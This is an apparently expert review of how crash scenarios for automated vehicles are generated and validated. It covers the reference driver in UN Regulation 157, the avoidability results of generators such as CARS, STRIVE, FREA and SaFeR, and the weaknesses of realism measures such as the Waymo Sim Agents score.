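The best-known standard comes from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes it as the first global regulation on approving automated driving systems, adopted in 2021. Amendments from June 2022, listed as adopted in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Where the regulation sets no specific rule, the text reproduced by Lexploria requires the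 system to limit danger at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. Two driver models make this requirement testable for three types of motorway event by sorting scenarios into those where the system has to avoid a crash and those where it doesn't.

Xiao and colleagues use one of these models, the Fuzzy Safety Model, as their main reference driver. It only brakes and never steers. It waits 0.75 seconds after a danger appears and then builds up its braking at 12.65 metres per second cubed. How hard it brakes depends on two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score rises when the driver could no longer stop safely if the car ahead braked hard, and the critical score rises when a collision is close at the present speeds. The braking, in metres per second squared, is:

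4 + 2 · (critical score), if the critical score is above zero

4 · (proactive score), otherwise

So the driver brakes gently when the gap is too short but no collision threatens, and brakes at between 4 and 6 when one does.

In the cut-in described earlier, another car pulls in while travelling 5 metres per second slower. The reference driver loses about 7 metres of the gap: 3.75 during its reaction time, 2.1 while the braking builds up, and 1.1 at full braking. If the gap is 8 metres and the system under test crashes, the crash was avoidable. If the gap is 6 metres, the reference driver crashes too, so a crash doesn't count against the system under the rule. But the invented vehicle from the earlier example, which reacted in half a second, got through a 6-metre cut-in without a crash. Some crashes that the reference driver can't avoid are therefore still physically avoidable, because it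 is a standard for what we can fairly expect.

### How CARS finds and sorts crashes

CARS starts from recorded traffic and first chooses which car will be the adversary. Ten times a second, it describes each nearby car with 13 numbers, such as its distance, heading and closing speed. A classifier built from decision trees turns these into a score for how likely that car is to create a conflict. The top-scoring car becomes the adversary, but CARS switches to a different car only after that car has held the top score for five steps in a row. In validation scenes, the car labelled as the adversary had the highest score 83% of the time and was in the top three 97.8% of the time. CARS switched adversaries in between 12% and 16% of runs.

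A diffusion model then controls the adversary. Its output at each step is a mixture of eight bell curves, so it can represent several manoeuvres plausible in the same traffic. Xiao and colleagues trained the model on recordings, then improved it with reinforcement learning in closed-loop simulation. The adversary is rewarded for closing the distance ahead of or behind the test vehicle, for being near it sideways and for moving nearer, with a bonus for a collision and a small penalty for taking time.

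Finally, CARS keeps the adversary on the exact path that led to the crash and puts the test vehicle back on its own recorded path, but lets the reference driver brake. If the two cars no longer touch, the crash was avoidable.

Xiao and colleagues ran this replay on 408 CARS collisions in scenes from nuScenes and on the collisions of three other generators. Two of these are SafeSim, which uses a diffusion model, and Bezier-CAT, a rule-based program that sends the adversary along a smooth curve to intercept the test vehicle. They also repeated the replay using as references a Japanese version of the careful driver (CC-JP) and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal set of rules about safe distances.

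| Generator | Avoidable, main model | Avoidable, CC-JP | Avoidable, RSS | Collisions per avoidable collision, main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 13.7 |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 4.7 |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 2.2 |
| CARS | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 1.1 |

The last column shows how much a tester would overstate failures by counting every collision as one. In STRIVE, 7.3% of collisions were avoidable (30 out of about 411), so a tester who reported all 411 would overstate the number of real failures about fourteenfold. If a vehicle crashed in 10% of a set of STRIVE scenarios and the same share of those crashes were avoidable, only about 0.7% of the tests would show a fault in the vehicle.

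For CARS, 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three models and only 2.2% under none. Even so, the choice of model greatly affects how many crashes the rule excuses. For the same CARS recordings, it excuses 2.9% of collisions under RSS and 20.3% under CC-JP, seven times as many.

An avoidable crash can still be extremely rare, so the filter removes unfair tests without correcting the skew of the rest.

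### Problems with the comparison

Xiao and colleagues say CARS aims for avoidable collisions, but the published reward doesn't refer to the reference driver, so an adversary gets the same bonus for an unavoidable crash as for an avoidable one. The high share of avoidable collisions seems to come partly from how gently the adversary drives. Its peak acceleration averages 2.3 metres per second squared, compared with 6.1 for STRIVE's adversaries, and the reward is higher for a sustained approach than for a sudden swerve, which gives the reference driver time to brake. The mixture of manoeuvres also matters. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight bell curves with one, the avoidable share fell to 45.2%.

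The planner under test probably also accounts for part of the 88.7% avoidable share. Of the 362 avoidable CARS crashes, the reference driver could have prevented 129 with no more than comfortable braking and 207 with a moderate response. Only 26 were hard to avoid. A planner that crashes where light braking would be enough is not very good. Suppose a better one avoided all the easy and moderate cases but still crashed in the other 72, of which 26 were hard and 46 unavoidable. The avoidable share would then be 26 out of 72, or 36%, even with the same generator. Xiao and colleagues tried two other planners and got 87.8% and 86.0%, but both also use diffusion, so they may have similar weaknesses. The 88.7% therefore depends on both the generator and the planner.

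The reference driver in the replay can't steer, so it will crash in some scenarios where a person would have swerved. Xiao and colleagues point out that their figures are therefore lower bounds, because a driver who can also steer could avoid any crash that the reference driver avoids just by braking. If so, a more capable driver might have avoided more of STRIVE's crashes, and the overstatement is at most fourteenfold.

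The lower bound may not hold, though. The published formula for the speed in the replay is

replay speed = recorded speed − speed removed by the reference driver's braking

with a minimum of zero. The recorded speed already includes any braking by the system under test. If the system was slowing at 4 metres per second squared and the reference driver adds 6, the car in the replay slows at 10, well beyond the reference driver's own limit. Taken literally, the formula would make some crashes look avoidable when they weren't. How many depends on how hard the planners were already braking when they crashed.

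Replaying the adversary's path unchanged can also make the crash too easy to avoid. In the original run, the adversary adjusts its course as the test vehicle moves. In the replay it can't, so if the test vehicle arrives slightly later, the adversary may pass harmlessly in front of it. A live adversary might have followed the test vehicle and hit it anyway. An ordinary human driver in the adversary's place would more likely have braked too, so neither the fixed nor the live adversary is obviously the right choice.

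The reference driver suits some crashes much better than others. Xiao and colleagues' version brakes only if the other car is ahead, slower, and moving sideways towards it fast enough to get in its way. If a car hits the test vehicle from behind or from alongside, the replay repeats the original crash exactly, and the crash counts as unavoidable. This approach is reasonable for motorway cut-ins, but at a German roundabout only 57.5% of CARS's collisions were avoidable, compared with 76.4% on Chinese motorways. Xiao and colleagues attribute some of the drop to curved paths, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash. Their tests also included no pedestrians or cyclists.

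The researchers who designed CARS also ran the comparison, which is normal in this field but still a reason for caution. The SafeSim figure is based on about 29 crashes, 13 of them avoidable. With so few crashes, the true avoidable share could be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The gap between STRIVE and CARS is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears with all three reference models.

### Why STRIVE's own check did not help

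STRIVE discards any crash for which it finds no escape, and in the original experiment it found an escape for 86.8% of crashes. Surprisingly, a careful driver could avoid only 7.3% of STRIVE's collisions in the later comparison.

STRIVE's check tests whether any escape exists, while the regulation's tests whether a careful driver would find one in time. STRIVE's optimisation is given the other cars' future movements before it chooses a path. It can steer, and it has no reaction time. In the 6-metre cut-in, it could slow down two seconds before the other car moved and leave plenty of room. The reference driver has no reason to slow down until the cut-in begins, and by then it needs 7 metres. A scenario like this therefore passes STRIVE's check and fails the regulation's, and both results are correct.

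Differences in set-up may also account for some of the gap. Xiao and colleagues tested a different planner from Rempe and colleagues. They also mention scoring STRIVE's "generated collisions" but don't say whether the solvability check had removed any. If they scored the crashes before the check, some of the 93% would never have reached STRIVE's final output. Running the reference driver on the crashes that pass STRIVE's check would settle this.

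### Building avoidability into the search

Filtering after the search wastes most of the effort if nine in ten crashes are discarded. Some generators try to produce only avoidable scenarios from the start, using an idea from control theory called the *largest feasible region*, which contains every situation from which some way of driving would keep the vehicle safe.

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, define it through a function h that is −1 while every other vehicle is more than a set distance away and a positive number once one comes closer. For a situation s, let

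V(s) = the lowest value, over all ways of driving, of the highest h from then on

V(s) is zero or less if at least one way of driving keeps every other vehicle from getting too close, and positive if no way of driving can. Nobody can compute V exactly in city traffic, so Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from recorded runs of several driving systems. They used several because a single system might fail to escape from situations that a better one could handle, which would make the region where V(s) is zero or less look too small.

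While the test vehicle stays inside the region, FREA's adversary learns to cause as much trouble as it can. If the next step would take the vehicle outside, the adversary instead learns to help it back in. At junctions in the simulated Town05, the same test vehicle crashed in 37.5% of runs against an adversary without this limit and in 5% against FREA's. The share that Chen and colleagues classify as infeasible fell much less, from 35.6% to 31.1%. They acknowledge that the learned region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data. FREA's adversaries also tend to break traffic rules.

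Limiting the adversary also made the results depend less on which driving system it had trained against. PlanT, one of the driving systems in the experiment, crashed in 61% of runs in Town05 when the unlimited adversary had trained against a different system and in 45% when it had trained against PlanT itself. With FREA, the limited adversary, the figures were 10% and 9%.

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the same kind of limit into a generator that chooses from 3,969 possible moves, each combining one of 63 levels of acceleration with one of 63 levels of turning. A traffic model ranks the moves by probability, and SaFeR keeps the 20 most likely. Among those that leave the test vehicle inside the estimated region, it picks the one that brings the adversary closest to that vehicle. If all 20 would push the test vehicle out, SaFeR picks the one with the lowest V.

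Cui and colleagues measured the effect in two stages. They first replayed the test vehicle's recorded path to see whether the adversary created a real conflict, then gave control of the vehicle to a planner that could react.

| Generator, on Waymo's open motion data | Collisions with the recorded path | Scenarios that the planner solved |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| SaFeR without the feasible region | 82.7% | 52.7% |
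| FREA | 53.6% | 71.9% |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% |

The limit made SaFeR's scenarios much easier to solve and removed only a few conflicts. However, the planner that solved them had also driven in a third of the runs used to teach SaFeR's network the feasible region. A different planner might solve more or fewer, and one planner's failure doesn't prove that a scenario is unsolvable. The feasible region also has the same weakness as STRIVE's check, because it includes every situation with a theoretical escape, even if a careful driver wouldn't find it within a second. Neither FREA nor SaFeR tests its scenarios against the driver in Regulation 157.

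### When an unavoidable crash is the vehicle's own fault

Discarding unavoidable crashes can also hide real failures. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) distinguishes between staying out of a conflict and responding well to one. A reference driver who takes over when the danger appears tests only the response, because that driver starts with the speed, lane and following distance set by the system under test. If these were bad enough, no driver could have avoided the crash from that point.

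Suppose a vehicle follows a van at 50 km/h with a gap of 8 metres, and the van brakes at 7 m/s². A driver with the reference driver's reaction time and braking limits needs a gap of about 16 metres to avoid hitting it, so the replay ends in a crash and the filter discards the scenario as unfair. But the vehicle was following too closely. Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 20.8 metres at that speed, and from there the same driver would have stopped with almost 5 metres to spare.

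This error favours vehicles that drive badly. Suppose one vehicle keeps its distance and has 10 avoidable crashes in 1,000 tests. Another tailgates and has 60 crashes in the same number of tests, but in 55 of them it was already too close for the reference driver to stop. Filtering out those 55 leaves the tailgating vehicle with 5 failures and the other with 10.

FREA and SaFeR can make the same mistake during the search, where it's harder to notice. Both make the adversary back off when the test vehicle leaves the feasible region, whether the adversary or the test vehicle caused it. A test vehicle that keeps driving itself to the edge of the region will therefore face a less aggressive adversary than one that stays well inside.

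Simple filters don't look at the cause either. In *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance*, Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) treat any situation with a time to collision below 0.2 seconds as unavoidable and exclude it. Their test for an unavoidable crash is much stricter than the regulation's, whose driver has not begun to brake after 0.2 seconds and needs about 1.4 seconds to avoid a crash in the 5-metres-per-second cut-in. Many crashes that are unavoidable by the regulation's standard would therefore count as failures under the 0.2-second filter.

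### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo assesses its vehicles with a more elaborate reference driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, describes a model that both brakes and steers. It is based on active inference, which treats behaviour as an attempt to avoid surprise and counts a crash as a very unwelcome surprise.

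The model estimates another car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow, and it can't detect growth below a certain rate. It then simulates many ways in which the other car might continue, at first giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules. Evidence that the current plan is failing builds up, and once the total passes a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and selects the best. The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals.

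The model's reaction time therefore varies with the situation. In one simulated run at 15 metres per second, the car ahead braked, and the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move its foot, a total of 1.4 seconds. The driver in Regulation 157 would have started braking after 0.75 seconds. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested it unchanged on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path. The model's typical reaction times in this test were mostly within 0.2 seconds of people's.

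The model also crashes in situations where people do. In one experiment, an oncoming car drifted across the road straight towards the driver, and most human participants in a driving simulator hit it. The model hit it in 82.3% of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it evaluate ten times as many plans, the collision rate fell to 51.6%. When they removed its uncertainty about where the other car would go, it avoided every collision by steering early. They caution that this was the better choice only in hindsight, because the oncoming car might have returned to its own lane and met the driver there. The same caution applies to STRIVE's check and to any other search for an escape that uses information about what happens next.

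A more humanlike reference driver is not necessarily a better standard. If people usually crash in a situation, the model usually will too, and testers who use it as a filter will excuse most of the vehicle's crashes there. But an automated vehicle can consider more plans than a frightened person can, and the experiment suggests that this alone would prevent some of those crashes. The model's behaviour also varies from run to run. In the drifting-car scenario, it avoids a crash about 18% of the time, so it makes more sense to compare its crash probability with the vehicle's than to label each crash avoidable or unavoidable.

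Waymo (2026) presents the model as a benchmark for a careful, competent driver and reports that it can also represent drivers who anticipate risks and never enter the conflict. That would address the problem of the tailgating vehicle. The model does include a preference for keeping a safe distance, but the published experiments start with speeds and gaps already set and measure what happens after the other driver does something dangerous. They are good evidence of how the model reacts, but much weaker evidence of how it anticipates risks. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in what the standard requires, though it has released the research code for non-commercial use so that others can check it.

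Testers could run each crash twice with any reference driver, once from the moment the danger appears and once from the start of the scenario, so that the reference driver chooses its own speed and following distance. The tailgating crash would be avoidable only in the second run, which correctly identifies the following distance as the cause. But the adversary's recorded path becomes less plausible the earlier the reference driver takes over. A car that squeezed in 6 metres ahead of one vehicle might not have changed lanes in front of another that was 20 metres further back.

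## Checking whether generated road users move realistically

Even a crash that a careful driver could have avoided may begin with a movement that no real road user would make. A *realism check* compares how a generated road user moves with how real ones can and do move. Developers use many different checks. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined ten earlier reviews and found that all of them named validating scenarios as a major challenge, citing the lack of standard measures of quality.

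"Realistic" can mean several things. A movement is *possible* if a real vehicle and driver could make it, and *typical* if drivers often make it in that situation. A test set is *representative* if each movement appears in it as often as it does on the road. A car that drifts across the centre line at 50 km/h is possible but not typical. That one scenario can't show whether the set is representative, because that depends on how many similar scenarios the set contains. The crash rate weights each scenario by p, its probability on the road, so only frequency affects it directly.

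### Physical limits

The simplest check sets limits on acceleration, jerk (how fast the acceleration changes) and lateral acceleration (the sideways acceleration in a bend). For a car at speed v on a curve of radius r, the lateral acceleration is v²/r. A car that takes a curve with a 15-metre radius at 50 km/h needs almost 13 m/s², but ordinary tyres on a dry road supply only roughly 8 to 10 m/s².

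Without such limits, a search can easily produce movements that cars can't make. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained a baseline adversary in motorway traffic, rewarding it only for danger and placing no constraint on its actions. It accelerated at up to 10.6 m/s², enough to go from standstill to 100 km/h in 2.6 seconds. Its steering angle reached 3.4 radians, or about 195 degrees, while the front wheels of a real car turn by about 40 degrees.

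Most of the implausible driving that a search can produce is still within physical limits. For example, a car that drifts across the centre line at constant speed has almost no acceleration in any direction.

An acceleration limit can wrongly reject realistic driving if the tester sets it too low. In Hao and colleagues' simulation of normal traffic, accelerations ranged from −3.1 to 2.1 m/s². A tester who took that range as the limit would reject the careful driver in Regulation 157, who brakes at up to 6 m/s². Measurement noise also causes false rejections. Trackers typically record positions ten times a second, so a 10-centimetre error in one position creates a false acceleration of 20 m/s² at that instant. Hao and colleagues therefore excluded recorded clips with accelerations above 8 m/s² and smoothed the rest, but smoothing can make real emergency braking look gentler than it was.

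### Staying on the road

A second check compares each path with the map and rejects vehicles that leave the road. This catches cars that cut across a pavement or drive through a building, but not cars that go the wrong way down a street or run a red light, because those stay on the road.

A realism check can also reject real driving. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a recorded scene in which a human-driven car appears to hit the edge of the road only because of noise in the observations. A manual review of the validation data found such cases in about 6% of scenes.

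Researchers disagree about whether leaving the road is unrealistic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes collisions and road departures as "unambiguous indicators of unrealistic driving" because human drivers almost never do either. The developers of *RCG*, the generator that draws on real crashes, built on an earlier generator, SEAL, whose realism measure penalised adversaries for leaving the road. They dropped the penalty because leaving the road is common in real crashes.

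Both can be right, because one is about all driving and the other is about crashes. Suppose that out of a million encounters, ten involve a driver leaving the road and five end in a crash, and that two of those five crashes involve a road departure. Filtering out road departures would then remove only 0.001% of the encounters but 40% of the crashes.

### Comparing distributions with recordings

Limits apply to one vehicle at a time, but a tester can also pool the speeds or accelerations from many generated scenarios. Testers commonly use two measures of how far the pooled distribution is from the recorded one.

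The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average amount by which one has to shift the values in one distribution to turn it into the other. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

Suppose recorded drivers brake at a peak of 1 m/s² in 80% of stops and 3 m/s² in the other 20%. Generators A and B both match the gentle stops, but A's harder stops peak at 4 m/s² and B's at 9 m/s², close to the limit of the tyres. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of stops that must be shifted to match the recordings by the size of the shift, which gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 m/s² for A and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 m/s² for B. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.2 for both, because in each case a fifth of the stops fall where the recordings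 have none, and the formula doesn't account for how far away they are.

Either measure will detect a generator whose cars brake too hard overall. Neither accounts for context, so a generator whose cars brake as often and as hard as real ones, but on empty roads for no reason, gets a perfect score. Both are also barely affected by rare events. If B's violent braking replaced only one stop in 100,000, the Wasserstein distance would drop to 0.00006, although those stops might cause most of the rear-end crashes. Both will also give a worse score to a good set of dangerous scenarios, because people brake harder in danger than in the everyday traffic that makes up most of the recordings.

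The developers of *RCG* measured Wasserstein distances for several sets of scenes. GOOSE, like SEAL, is an earlier adversarial generator.

| Scenes | Distance for yaw (turning) | Distance for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recorded traffic, unmodified | 0.134 | 0.032 |
| Hard recorded traffic, unmodified | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| GOOSE | 0.138 | 0.617 |
| SEAL | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| SEAL with RCG | 0.135 | 0.117 |

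The yaw column is close to useless because an adversarial generator scores within 3% of unmodified traffic on it. Acceleration separates the generators much better, but by that measure the hard recorded scenes are further from reality than the ordinary ones, even though both are real. RCG's developers call these distances a "rough proxy" that misses important aspects of how vehicles interact.

### Likelihood under a learned model

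A model trained on traffic data can account for context, so it can penalize a car that brakes on an empty road. STRIVE's penalty on improbable latent vectors works this way, and so does the method of Hao and colleagues.

They first trained two neural networks against each other. One drives a simulated car, and the other learns to tell that driving from recorded human driving. Training continues until the second network can no longer tell them apart, and the first then serves as a model of natural driving. A third network, the adversary, learns from the reward

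danger + 0.02 · naturalness

The danger term rises as the adversary gets closer to the vehicle under test. It increases by 1 if the adversary hits that vehicle and decreases by 1 if it hits anyone else. Naturalness lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the adversary's choice of actions departs from what the natural driver would do in the same place.

Across 2,000 simulated runs, this lowered the share ending in a collision with the vehicle under test from 62.8% to 42.2%. In junction traffic, the naturalness score rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but the danger score fell from 0.90 to 0.52.

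Hao and colleagues argue that generators without a naturalness term produce counter-intuitive crashes, which lead to "ineffective tests and misleading safety reports". They sorted collisions into ten types and labelled three as counter-intuitive: T-shaped collisions, rear-to-rear collisions and being hit from behind at extreme speed. The baseline produced these, and their generator produced none. This supports their claim about the crashes, but the claimed effect on tests and safety reports is a reasonable inference, since they didn't examine any safety reports. A T-shaped collision is bizarre on the motorway, where they did most of this analysis. At a junction, it is what happens when somebody runs a red light, so a filter that rejected it there would remove a real hazard.

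Even with the naturalness term, the adversary's steering reached 1.64 radians, or 94 degrees. A reward for typical driving makes impossible driving less common but doesn't rule it out, so testers also need hard limits.

The natural driver also learned from selective data, as Hao and colleagues left out runs that ended early because the car crashed or left the road. Like STRIVE's traffic model, it is therefore a poor guide to crashes, and a check based on its likelihoods can wrongly pass or reject the crash movements that matter most.

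### The Sim Agents score

Waymo runs a public competition for traffic simulators, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, whose score has become a standard measure of realism. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, define realistic road users as ones that match the distribution of real-world driving. Estimating a crash rate requires this kind of realism, in which behaviors occur as often in simulation as they do on real roads.

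An entrant receives the first 1.1 seconds of each of 44,920 recorded scenes and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. The organisers then compare the 32 simulated futures with what really happened, on nine quantities. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their angular equivalents), three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the map (distance to the road edge and leaving the road). For each quantity, a histogram of the simulated futures gives a probability to the recorded value. If a simulated car collides in 4 of its 32 futures and the recorded car didn't collide, for example, it gets about 28/32, or 0.875. The final score is a weighted average of the nine results:

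score = Σ wⱼ · mⱼ

where mⱼ is the result for quantity j, and collisions and road departures have twice the weight of the others.

| Entry in 2023 | Acceleration | Time to collision | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.044 | 0.734 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Constant speed and heading | 0.058 | 0.737 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
| MVTE, the winning model | 0.222 | 0.832 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
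| The recorded paths, copied | 0.330 | 0.881 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

Even a perfect copy scores only 0.722, because the histogram pools all eight seconds. If a car speeds up from 5 to 15 metres per second, its histogram spreads over that range, so each moment gets only a small share.

The score is lower when cars crash too often, leave the road or move in ways unlike those in the recordings, and the simplest models do badly. But some of its parts barely distinguish realistic movement from unrealistic movement. Road users that move at random score 0.734 for time to collision, compared with 0.881 for the real recordings, probably because most road users aren't about to hit anything most of the time.

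A high score is also compatible with unsafe driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest score, 0.755, collided more often than a rival with 0.725. The rival had learned mainly by driving against copies of itself. Without any pull towards human driving, the same kind of training still reached 0.68. And the score can mark down safer driving. In the scenes where noise puts the recorded car over the edge of the road, a model whose cars stay on the road gets a lower mark than one that reproduces the error, according to *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*

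Scores from different years aren't comparable because the organisers revise the calculation annually. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists a new measure for traffic-light violations among the changes for 2025. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that the constant-speed model scored 0.287 in the 2023 results and 0.3985 on the 2025 test server, although its driving hadn't improved. So a recent score of 0.755 doesn't mean that a simulator has become more realistic than the recordings. Some developers now also train on the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses it as the reward for fine-tuning a traffic model. After such training, a high score is weaker evidence of realism, because the model may have learned the quirks of the calculation as well as how people drive.

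The greatest weakness for estimating risk is the small sample. The test scenes total about 100 hours. If each contained 20 vehicles moving at 30 miles per hour, they would cover about 60,000 vehicle-miles. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, that distance would produce about 0.1 crashes, so a simulator in which nobody ever crashed could get nearly full marks for collisions.

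The opposite error is just as hard to interpret. If hardly any recorded road users collided, the winning model's score of 0.893 suggests that its simulated road users collided in roughly a tenth of their eight-second futures. At 30 miles per hour, a human driver's chance of a reported crash in eight seconds is about one in eight million. The score correctly favours models with fewer collisions, but a model could cut that collision rate a thousandfold and still produce crashes hundreds of times too often.

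### Human judges and language models

People can easily judge whether a scene looks right, and all these measures are substitutes for that judgement. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested how well automatic checks match it. They studied image classifiers rather than driving, but their two automatic validators resemble the learned traffic models, and one, SelfOracle, was originally a tool for automated driving.

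Five programs altered or generated images of handwritten digits, house numbers and pizzas until a classifier made a mistake. Automated validators then checked the images. Each used an autoencoder trained on real images and rejected any image that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. Riccio and Tonella also had 220 people judge the same images, two people per image, and counted an image as valid if both could name what it showed. The validators agreed with the human judgments 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match.

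The average hides how the validators went wrong. Adding up the counts for all the images gives:

| Validator | Valid images it rejected | Invalid images it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV | 216 of 819 (26%) | 55 of 95 (58%) |
| SelfOracle | 107 of 819 (13%) | 66 of 95 (69%) |

People judged nearly all the images valid. A program that accepted every image would therefore have agreed with them about 88% of the time, averaged in the same way, which is more often than either validator did. An agreement rate is of little use without the separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection.

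The validators rejected many readable digits with a little noise behind them because the real digits all have a black background. On the richest set of images, they accepted everything, including incoherent patchworks of realistic textures. The equivalent errors in driving would be rejecting a plausible manoeuvre because it is missing from the recordings, and accepting a scene in which every car moves smoothly but the scene as a whole makes no sense.

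Human judges have limits too. The two assessors disagreed on 24% to 32% of the house-number images from each generator, and Riccio and Tonella left those images out of the comparison. Images judged valid could also be unfair tests. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed the original digit, so many of the classifier's supposed mistakes may have been correct answers. A natural-looking traffic scene can likewise be an unfair test if it ends in a crash that no driver could have avoided.

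People who watch generated traffic can notice absurd behavior that no formula covers. But they are poor judges of how often a behavior occurs on real roads, because a clip doesn't show whether it happens once in 10,000 miles or once in 10 million. They may also reject real crashes as unrealistic, because crashes often look absurd.

A language model could judge far more scenarios than people can, but testers would have to measure its errors in the same way. Zhou and colleagues warn that scenarios written by language models can read coherently and still contain paths that no vehicle could follow. A language model judging from a written description might miss the same fault, so it makes sense to check physical limits separately.

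### How a filter for typical driving hides danger

Dangerous driving is unusual almost by definition, so a filter that keeps only typical behaviour tends to remove real hazards along with the unrealistic scenarios.

Suppose that in 100 of every million encounters another driver does something very unusual, and the system under test crashes in 5 of those. It crashes twice in the other 999,900, so its overall crash rate is 7 per million. A filter that keeps the most typical 99.99% of encounters removes exactly those 100. The crash rate in the remaining encounters is about 2 per million, less than a third of the true rate, even though the filtered traffic matches real traffic almost perfectly by any measure of distance. Reweighting the results can't correct this error because the removed encounters are no longer in the data.

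Montali and colleagues saw something similar in their competition. Several teams improved their results by searching for futures with few collisions or by discarding futures that contained one. Montali and colleagues point out that this trims the tail of the distribution, since real traffic includes close calls, crashes and distracted drivers. It can also make the automated vehicle look safer than it is. A poor planner should sometimes crash in realistic traffic, and deleting every run with a collision removes the crashes that the planner caused.

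*RCG* tries to avoid this by learning what dangerous driving looks like from real crashes. Its developers started with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos and removed those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage from before the crash, which left about 144 scenarios. They used software to reconstruct the paths of the 385 road users involved, and labelled each one's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe.

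In 83 of the 117 unsafe cases, the road user carried on without any manoeuvre when they should have reacted. Most of the evasive braking and swerving in these videos came from people who were making the crash less likely or less severe. So a check on acceleration would find little wrong with many of the dangerous road users, and might reject some who were trying to avoid the crash.

RCG uses these paths to refine a neural network that had already learned from ordinary traffic to place similar behaviour close together. For a new scene, a separate model generates 32 ways the adversary might continue. RCG keeps the 6 that come closest to the vehicle under test and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. Compared with SEAL alone, this produced more near misses and glancing collisions and fewer cars driving straight into the side of another. The tests also became easier, with the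 vehicles under test completing 39.1% of them, compared with 33.2% for SEAL. RCG can only choose from the continuations the other model generates, so it will miss any mistakes real drivers make that aren't among them.

RCG can make an adversary behave more like the people in real crashes, but its videos, like any crash records, don't show how often people behave that way. A tester who wants to estimate risk is therefore better off rejecting only impossible scenarios and keeping the unusual ones, each with an estimate of how often it occurs. For the car that drifts across the centre line, the tester would count such drifts over many miles of ordinary traffic, including those where nobody was hit.

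## Checking whether road users respond to one another

A scene can be unrealistic even when each vehicle's movement is realistic on its own. Suppose a recording shows one car following another at 15 metres per second, 10 metres apart. A tester replaces the front driver with the system under test, which drives 1.5 metres per second slower. If the rear car repeats its recorded path, it hits the front car after 6.7 seconds. The rear car's speed, acceleration and position on the road all come from a real driver, so it passes every check that looks at one vehicle at a time. But hardly any real driver would close a gap for nearly seven seconds without braking. Similarly, after two cars collide at a junction, the rest of the traffic might drive through the wreckage at normal speed.

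An *interaction-consistency check* tests whether the road users in a scenario respond to one another plausibly. These responses directly affect the crash rate, because the same mistake by the vehicle may or may not cause a crash, depending on what the others do. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) lists interaction consistency among the requirements that earlier surveys of the field neglected. It also lists "counterfactual validity under intervention", which means that simulated traffic should still behave sensibly when the tested vehicle does something it didn't do in the recording.

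### False collisions in log replay

Log replay fails this requirement by design, because the other road users can't react to anything. In *SimNet* (2021), Bergamini, Ye and colleagues at Lyft's self-driving division measured how much this matters. They trained a traffic simulator on more than 1,000 hours of recordings. At each step, a neural network takes a bird's-eye picture centred on one road user and predicts that road user's steering and speed. The simulator does this separately for everyone in the scene, moves them all, draws new pictures and repeats.

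To test reactions, a stationary car was placed in front of a moving one. The driver simulated by SimNet avoided a collision in 97% of scenes, and the driver replayed from a log avoided none. Log replay still has a perfect score on distance from the recorded paths, because it repeats them exactly, while SimNet's road users were an average of 2.99 metres away from theirs after five seconds.

Bergamini and colleagues then ran the same planner in both kinds of traffic and counted its errors:

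| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness (failing to move when it should) | 32 | 124 |

Some of the 60 rear collisions were false, because the planner drove slightly slower than the recorded driver and the car behind ran into it. Others revealed a real fault, which was that the planner failed to set off at a green light. Both kinds disappeared in SimNet, where the car behind waited. A tester who counted only collisions would have seen the total drop from 66 to 13 and might have missed the fault at the green light.

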